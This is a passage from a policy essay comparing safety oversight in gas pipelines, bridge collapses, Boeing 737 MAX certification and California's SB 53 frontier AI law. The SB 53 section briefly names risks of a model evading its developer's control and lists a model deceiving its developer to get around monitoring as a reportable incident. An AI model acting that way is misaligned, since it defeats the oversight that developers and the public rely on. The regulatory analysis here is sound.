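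The NTSB's list of earlier accidents suggests that better equipment would have prevented more of them than licensing would. It had investigated seven other cases since 1969 in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure system. Three involved mistakes by workers, such as opening the wrong valve. Three involved outside damage, from a bulldozer, a backhoe and a burst water main. In the seventh, in El Paso, a company isolated a main with the sensing lines still attached. An engineer's seal on construction plans would probably have prevented few of the other six.

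Columbia Gas had a lot to lose. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to a federal pipeline safety offence and paid a fine of about $53 million, twice its profit from the pipe-replacement programme over the relevant years. NiSource agreed to sell the company, and Eversource bought it for $1.1 billion. Residents and businesses received a $143 million settlement, and another of $56 million ended the state's investigations. The state's earlier fines were much smaller. It had imposed nine on Columbia Gas for violations between 2012 and 2016, totalling $697,500, including $75,000 for an overpressurisation in Taunton. Larger fines might have made managers take their reviews more seriously, but no penalty could have made the reviewers correct a mistake they had not noticed.

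### What happened to the exemption for gas work

Massachusetts withdrew its exemption for risky gas work within two months of the NTSB's advice. In October 2019 the NTSB (2019) wrote to the governors of 31 other states and asked them to require a licensed engineer's approval and seal on all future gas infrastructure projects. A corrected version of its final report later raised the number of states to 34.

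The states' response has been uneven. NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020) describes a Virginia law that passed in April 2020 and took effect the following January. It requires a professional engineer to be in responsible charge of any gas project that poses a material risk to the public. The state's utility commission must consider factors including new mains, regulator stations and changes in pressure when deciding which projects qualify. The industry accepted the wording, perhaps because it leaves routine work exempt.

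New York considered a similar rule in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the public service law and the education law* (2021), which would have required a seal on gas plans that the state's utility commission determined could pose a material risk. The Senate passed the bill in February 2021, but it died in the Assembly the following January, according to Plural Policy's *S 544*. Florida was also on the NTSB's list, and its statutes still exempted utility employees in 2025.

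The gas industry's main objection is that a licence is not the only proof of competence. The American Public Gas Association, a trade body for publicly owned gas utilities, made this point when Massachusetts was writing its rules, though it agreed that people with the right knowledge and skills should approve drawings that affect safety (APGA, 2019).

A technician who has maintained regulator stations for twenty years may know more about sensing lines than a licensed engineer who designs bridges. But if the company decides who is competent, the check is still internal, and nobody answers to a state licensing board for it.

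Congress came closer to the industry's view. A US Senate bill would originally have required a professional engineer to review and approve all pipeline construction and maintenance documents. Senators dropped this provision when they merged the bill into a larger one, and congressional staff told NSPE that the aim was to win bipartisan support. The law Congress passed in 2020 instead requires "relevant qualified personnel" to review and certify construction plans. They can be licensed engineers, subject matter experts or other employees with the necessary knowledge.

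The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), then had to turn this into a rule. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) accepted that a professional engineer could best ensure a high-quality review. But the agency did not know whether every state had enough professional engineers, and feared a shortage would delay repairs. It proposed to let other qualified people certify the plans, though it expected gas companies to use a licensed engineer for the most complex and dangerous projects if one was available. The rule would also require companies to identify and control any hazard that a significant change introduces, which Columbia Gas did not do. States could still set a stricter standard.

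An advisory committee supported the proposal on May 28, 2026, with conditions. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (2026), by Energy Worldnet, a company that serves pipeline operators, reports that PHMSA was considering limiting the certifiers to licensed engineers and subject matter experts, with an exception for simple like-for-like replacements that need no design plans. "Subject matter expert" does not refer to any licence, so under this version a gas company could still choose one of its own employees to certify its plans. The final rule was still pending in June.

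Since January 2019, NiSource has had a stricter policy of its own, which requires a professional engineer's seal on complex projects, including those that need a temporary bypass pipe or have more than two connections to existing pipes. The NTSB accepted the company's argument that requiring a seal on every standard job would delay the reform too much. The work in Lawrence used a bypass pipe, so a similar job would probably need a seal today.

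### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Merrimack Valley case shows what can happen when no licensed engineer is in charge of the work. To judge what a licence adds, we also need cases in which a licensed engineer was in charge and the structure still failed.

On July 17, 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd at a dance, killing 114 people and injuring about 200. No industrial exemption applied. Jack Gillum, a licensed engineer, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, another licensed engineer at his firm, was the project engineer.

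The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of both walkways, and a nut on the rod held up the beam at each level. The company that made the steelwork proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. The first would hang the upper walkway from the roof, and the second would hang the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one.

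Suppose each walkway puts a load of 10 tonnes on each hanging point. The change then has this effect:

| Part | Load in the original design | Load as built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between the roof and the upper walkway | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Nut under the upper walkway's beam | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Rod between the two walkways | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Nut under the lower walkway's beam | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

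The total weight is the same in both designs, which may be why the change looked harmless. In the original, the long rod carries the lower walkway's weight directly to the roof, and the nut under the upper beam holds only the upper walkway. As built, the lower walkway hangs from the upper beam, so that nut has to hold both walkways. On the night of the collapse, an upper beam gave way around its nut and the rod pulled through.

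The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, found that the original connection would also have been too weak, with only about 60 per cent of the strength that the city's building code required. With the load doubled, the connection had about 30 per cent of the required strength.

A short calculation would have revealed the problem, but neither company did one. The engineers expected the steel company to design the connection, and the steel company believed the engineers had already done so. Gillum's firm approved the revised drawings. Much like the managers at Columbia Gas, each company assumed someone else was checking the detail, even though one of the people involved had put his seal on the design.

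The licence made more difference after the Kansas City collapse than before it. Missouri's licensing board disciplined both engineers, and they lost their licences in the state. A court upheld the decision and rejected the argument that the steel company was responsible for the connection. In the Merrimack Valley, by contrast, the NTSB could not determine exactly how the engineering, construction and regulation departments had jointly failed to plan for the sensing lines, because the departments had kept so few records. Responsible charge settled in advance who would answer for the collapse, even though it did not prevent it. Engineers who know they will have to answer for a failure have a reason to be careful on later projects.

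### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, six months before the Merrimack Valley explosions, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed onto a road near Miami, killing six people. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge, with a licensed engineer in responsible charge. The exemption for manufacturers did not apply because the bridge was a public structure designed by consultants.

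The main span was a concrete truss, a frame of diagonal and vertical members between a deck and a canopy. The NTSB found that FIGG had miscalculated the connection where two of these members met the deck at the northern end, underestimating the load on it and overestimating its strength. Large cracks appeared there before the collapse. On the morning of March 15, the FIGG engineer told a meeting that the cracks were not a safety concern, and traffic continued underneath. The span fell that afternoon while a crew was tightening steel rods inside the damaged member.

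The design had also gone through an outside review, which internal review is supposed to make unnecessary. Florida's transportation department required an independent firm to review complex bridge designs, and FIGG hired Louis Berger to do this. The reviewers analysed the finished bridge but not the construction stages, although the main span had to stand alone until the builders added the rest. They also did not check the connections between the members. The NTSB named this inadequate review as a contributing factor and found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for this type of work.

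In both Lawrence and Miami, the reviewers did not check the part that mattered. An outside firm may do no better than a company's own staff if it lacks the expertise or checks too little. FIGG also chose and paid its reviewer, Louis Berger, as food companies choose and pay the panels that judge their ingredients. There is no evidence that this influenced Louis Berger's conclusions, but it let the two firms agree on a narrow review. The transportation department could have prevented this by checking Louis Berger's qualifications and insisting on a full review. An outside check therefore needs a competent reviewer and someone other than the designer to decide what it covers.

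### Do exemptions cause disasters?

Stuart Walesh argues that licensing exemptions have contributed to many disasters, though he concedes that statistical proof is missing. But even if an exemption applied to the work behind a disaster, we can blame the exemption only if we have reason to think that a licensed engineer in responsible charge would have acted differently. That depends mostly on whether the people involved knew about the danger.

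If they did, Walesh's argument is plausible. Ford's managers approved the Pinto although they knew its fuel tank could rupture at low speeds. If the law had required a licensed engineer to seal the design, that engineer could have refused, and Ford would have had to change the tank or find someone else willing to risk their licence. We cannot know whether the engineer would have refused, because a licensed engineer at a car maker still depends on it for a salary.

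The argument is weaker when nobody recognised the danger. The General Motors engineers who investigated stalling cars did not realise that a stall also disabled the airbags. They would not have learned this from having a duty to put the public first, although preparing the design for an engineer's seal might have led someone to check. The FIGG engineer had that duty and still misjudged the cracks.

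The Merrimack Valley accident is Walesh's best case because it falls between these two. NiSource knew that cutting off a sensing line could be catastrophic, but the people who approved the plan did not connect that knowledge with the job they were approving. Responsible charge requires somebody to make that kind of connection. Even so, its absence probably contributed less to the accident than the weak review process and the lack of better pressure protection.

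We cannot learn from lists of disasters how often licensing helps. States require licensed engineers for most public buildings and bridges, so most of their collapses will involve licensed engineers. Manufacturers and utilities are often exempt, so many of their accidents will involve unlicensed engineers. Both would be true even if licensing had no effect on safety. A fair comparison would need the number of failures per project among similar projects with and without a licensed engineer in charge. Ontario's study of factory accidents also lacked such a comparison group.

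Economists have studied the licensing of engineers mainly for its effects on jobs and pay. In a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Yoon Sun Hur, Morris Kleiner and Yingchun Wang compared the strictness of state licensing rules with the wages and working hours of civil, electrical and industrial engineers. They did not measure accidents, injuries or design errors. No study appears to have established whether engineering licences make the public safer.

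Such a study would be difficult because major accidents are rare. The NTSB lists only eight low-pressure gas accidents in about 50 years, including the Merrimack Valley, and most had little to do with construction plans. Smaller incidents would be more useful because they are more frequent. NiSource alone told investigators about four other overpressurisations and one near miss since 2004. Researchers could compare such incidents in Massachusetts and Virginia before and after the new laws with those in states that kept the exemption. They would need complete reports from gas companies, including mistakes that harmed nobody, and would have to allow for the pressure equipment that many companies have installed since 2018.

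## Government supervision: the Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Aircraft manufacturing is a favourable test of the fourth premise, government supervision, because the FAA has unusually strong powers over manufacturers. It writes the safety rules for airliners, must approve each design before an airline can use it, and can ground every aircraft of that design. It had all these powers over the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

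### How the FAA delegates its checks

An airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate lets the company build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. A federal statute allows the FAA to delegate this work to qualified private people, who can carry out the tests and inspections behind the certificates and even issue them. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time.

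The FAA has relied on such people for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigative report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with an FAA official.

A rule adopted in 2005 changed this by creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA now authorises the company, and an experienced company can choose the individuals who act for the FAA with little involvement from the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these individuals at the time of the MAX investigations, and it paid and supervised them. Their questions to the FAA mostly went through Boeing managers and advisers, which saved the agency's specialists time but gave them less contact with the engineers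 who knew the design. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of decisions made for the FAA, and thought that this check had gone under the new one.

The FAA still writes the rules, decides which tasks to delegate and issues the type certificate. Under the ODA system, the FAA's own engineers were supposed to handle new or safety-critical designs and review the delegated work according to its risk. Unlike an engineer working under the industrial exemption, a delegated Boeing employee always has federal requirements to check the design against, and the FAA can overrule the employee's decision.

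The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. A timeline compiled by the inspector general of the FAA's parent department (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) shows that the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### MCAS and the two crashes

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth new version. Boeing gave it larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in three steps:

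1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.
2. When the sensor reported a large angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.
3. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still reported a large angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

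The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development. The original version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. They approved this more dangerous version to meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall, which the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

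On October 28, 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

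Boeing had assumed that pilots could handle an MCAS malfunction, and the first crew to face one did. But most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's permission.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, although the risk in any one month may have looked small. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX leaving Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

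### What Boeing knew and what the FAA knew

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. In their report, they identified several occasions when people at Boeing, including delegated employees, had information that might have changed the FAA's view of the aircraft.

| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
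|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, though several delegated employees later learned of the test |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, and a delegated employee concurred | Nothing of this decision, as far as the committee could find |
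| December 2015 | A delegated employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing of the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS | Its test pilots knew, but its offices for overseeing Boeing and for pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegated employee asked how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing of the question |
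| 2017 | A delegated employee knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, which Boeing went on delivering | Nothing at the time |

The employees who asked about the single sensor and repeated activation had identified the faults that later contributed to both crashes, but their colleagues explained the concerns away. On repeated activation, Boeing's reviewers made small adjustments to MCAS but concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". The employee had asked whether pilots could control the aircraft, but this conclusion addressed only whether the design complied with the rules. No specific rule required delegated employees to pass such concerns to the FAA.

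Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption after its simulator test, but it did not have to report the result. The Columbian, drawing on the inspector general's timeline, reports that in another analysis Boeing rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA never reviewed it.

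Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. In a September 2020 letter, a Boeing lawyer wrote that the staff had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the minutes of that meeting, the staff would use the name internally and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system. The reason recorded in the minutes was that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

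Boeing's silence is only part of the explanation, because the FAA's test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing had indicated early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail. Boeing filed no documents about the redesign. The test pilots knew because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA's pilot training office for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The office agreed without knowing that the system had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

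The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from US and foreign authorities, found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and then delegated it to Boeing. Insurance Journal quotes its finding that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists to the MAX, and that they knew too little about MCAS. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It had about one engineer for every 60 employees with delegated authority, and it also covered Boeing's other airliners.

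In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The committee's senior Republicans had said the same the previous summer, in a statement published by AJOT, and added that the assumptions behind the decisions needed another look. If they are right, the process itself is open to serious criticism, because it allowed the FAA to approve an airliner without understanding the software that could push its nose down.

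### Pressure on Boeing's staff and on the FAA

In November 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any decision on the MAX. Two of the programme's senior managers told the committee that they knew of the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

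The inspector general nevertheless found in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not make the delegated staff independent enough. One reason given in the report, according to World of Aviation, is that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

The FAA's own engineers, who were not paid by Boeing, also reported pressure. The agency surveyed its aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One respondent complained that companies kept "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the 7,147 safety staff replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But the committee also found cases in which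 FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

The problem continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the FAA's re-examination of the MAX, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The 2020 reform law

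Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress's research service, explains that the act made it unlawful to interfere with delegated employees, for instance by putting undue pressure on them. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which must approve new delegated employees whom large manufacturers select.

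The act also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The president had signed that law on October 5, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

The FAA has since done more of the important work itself instead of delegating it. In August 2026 it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilot alerts and other new or safety-critical areas. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engine anti-ice system. In October it approved the larger MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

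The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two remain open, both concerning weaknesses that the MAX exposed. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models. The other is to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

The reform law also required a panel of experts to study delegation at manufacturers of large aircraft. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over the company's safety culture.

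### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Nobody died, and the row of seats beside the hole was empty.

The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so no inspector checked the plug after it was closed. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA's surveillance and audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

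Delegation played a smaller part in this accident than in the crashes. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency itself had certified the Alaska aircraft. The FAA's statements date Boeing's loss of this authority to 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) lists it among the consequences of the door plug accident. An official inspecting the finished aircraft was unlikely to notice that the bolts were missing, because the cabin wall covered the place where they belonged. The FAA could have found the problem by watching the repair or checking whether Boeing's records matched the work.

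The agency then limited how many aircraft Boeing could build, which no licensing board could have done. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* puts the cap at 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing's output stayed well below the cap for most of 2024, partly because of a strike, and reached it in the second quarter of 2025.

### What Boeing paid

In 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly for failing to fix known problems or report them promptly. The agency settled them all for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if Boeing did not improve. The FAA had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead, so the settlement barred the two most senior people in the delegated unit from advocating for Boeing.

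In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred amount, HSToday reported. A separate $1.21 million settlement covered two cases involving alleged pressure on delegated employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In September 2025 the agency sought another $3.1 million over alleged violations that included the door plug. Together these sums come to less than $22 million, or about 0.1 per cent of Boeing's gross profit in 2018.

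The criminal case cost far more. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions and paid about $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines
- $500 million to the families of those who died
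- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by not doing enough to prevent and detect fraud. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing promised a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programmes. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 despite disagreeing that dismissal served the public interest. A jury had already acquitted the only person prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot.

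Boeing made these payments years after the decisions that led to them. The FAA's own sanction, grounding the MAX, came sooner and probably cost Boeing more, because the plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months and Boeing could deliver almost none during that time. But the FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash.

### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work, and commercial flying became extremely safe while they did so. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated roughly 90 million flights, and only one passenger died in an accident.

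The figures make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself. They are weaker evidence for the system Boeing used, because much of the improvement came before the 2005 rule took full effect, when the FAA still appointed the engineers itself. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance may also have contributed. The figures cover only American airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still citing the single death in ten years to foreign regulators.

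The strongest practical argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do all the certification work itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Much of this work is routine, and the manufacturer's engineers know the parts better than a visiting official. If FAA engineers had to check every bracket and seat fitting, they would have less time for a system like MCAS.

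The FAA used similar reasoning when it restored some of Boeing's authority. In May 2025 it renewed the company's overall authorisation for three years. That September the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency, which would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has been able to issue them for all its MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continues to inspect and audit the factories.

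The door plug accident supports this reasoning, since an official at the end of the production line did not prevent it. But the comparison is limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, and because eight months is a short time to observe rare failures. The FAA calls Boeing's delegated unit "an independent group within the company", but its members are still Boeing employees.

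### When delegation protects the public

The FAA always had the legal power to stop the MAX. It could have refused the type certificate, taken back any delegated task or grounded the aircraft after the first crash. But it lacked information that Boeing had and did not have enough experienced engineers to ask for it, and in December 2018 it did not act on its own warning. The fourth premise is therefore too weak if it means only that an agency keeps its formal powers.

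Delegation works best for familiar designs with clear tests, because the delegated engineer has little room for judgement and an official can easily repeat the check. MCAS was new, and its safety depended on an assumption about how quickly surprised pilots would react. The FAA's own staff should have assessed that assumption, and reassessed it when Boeing gave the software more power. The FAA came much closer to doing this with the MAX 7.

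Making delegated employees more independent would help, but it might not have been enough. Some of those who worried about MCAS spoke up inside Boeing, but they had no duty to tell the FAA and no easy way to do so. A duty to report might have achieved more than protection from their managers. The 2020 law now requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, but someone at the FAA still has to understand it and pass it to the right office.

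Officials also need to check a product before it is in use. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned about a plan to move engineers from checking designs in advance to auditing them afterwards. They argued that later audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that large numbers of aircraft could be carrying passengers by the time anyone found them. When the FAA grounded the MAX two years later, airlines worldwide already had more than 300.

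## What frontier AI laws require and what they leave to developers

In the United States, the main legal duties on frontier AI developers concern their own safety frameworks. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though people often still describe these frameworks as voluntary. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Developers still largely decide how strict their frameworks are, and no American statute requires an official to approve a frontier AI model before its release, as the FAA must approve an airliner.

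The laws that passed require little that leading companies had not already promised. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, included a duty to shut a model down completely in some circumstances and put obligations on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

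### Who the California law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning towards this total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

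Only large developers must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks these rules faces no fine under it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are above the computing threshold. Using estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS could identify only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom publish their computing totals. The threshold also leaves out any dangerous model trained with less computing power. Newsom had raised that objection to SB 1047, but SB 53 still relies on computing power.

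The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It can only recommend changes to the legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by rule, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What a framework must describe

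A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. Setting thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. Applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
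5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, from theft and tampering
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure that its staff follow these processes
10. Managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

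The second item matters most for who sets the standard. In Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it concerns "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Suppose one developer considers a model dangerous as soon as it gives a biology student any measurable help in making a pathogen, while another considers it dangerous only if it can guide the student through the whole process. Both developers comply, because each has set a threshold.

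The act does define catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
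- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

This specifies which disasters a developer has to plan for, but not how unlikely they must be before it may release the model. One company could reject a one-in-a-thousand chance as too high, while another could accept one in a hundred.

The act sets a low minimum. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no safeguards would not qualify, and the attorney general could sue the company for failing to publish a compliant framework. Suing over safeguards that exist but are weak would be much harder.

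An earlier draft of the bill required a safety protocol describing "in specific detail" how the developer tested for catastrophic risks, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final text instead requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters. Read literally, a company could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it rarely uses third parties.

SB 53 also gives developers more freedom than the HACCP rules give meat plants. A meat plant breaks the law if contaminated food leaves the building, but a developer whose model causes a disaster has not violated SB 53 if the developer followed its framework, reported the incident on time and made no misleading statements. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law, which the act leaves intact.

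### The duty to comply

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise that once risked mainly its reputation can now lead to a fine. This also gives the company a reason to promise less. The attorney general can find out whether a company kept a commitment to pause training when a model fails a certain test, but almost any response satisfies a commitment only to take appropriate measures.

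A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. But the justification does not need an official's approval, and the law does not forbid weakening the framework.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. It may do so on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to examine the summary first. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

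False statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework are illegal if they are materially misleading, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

### Reports to the state

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

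- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth does not require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

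Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This duty matters because companies may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed.

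The office receives all this information, but the act gives it no power to reject a risk assessment or order a developer to stop using a model. The FAA had both kinds of power over the Boeing 737 MAX but lacked important information, which is the problem California has tried to solve first.

### Whistleblowers and fines

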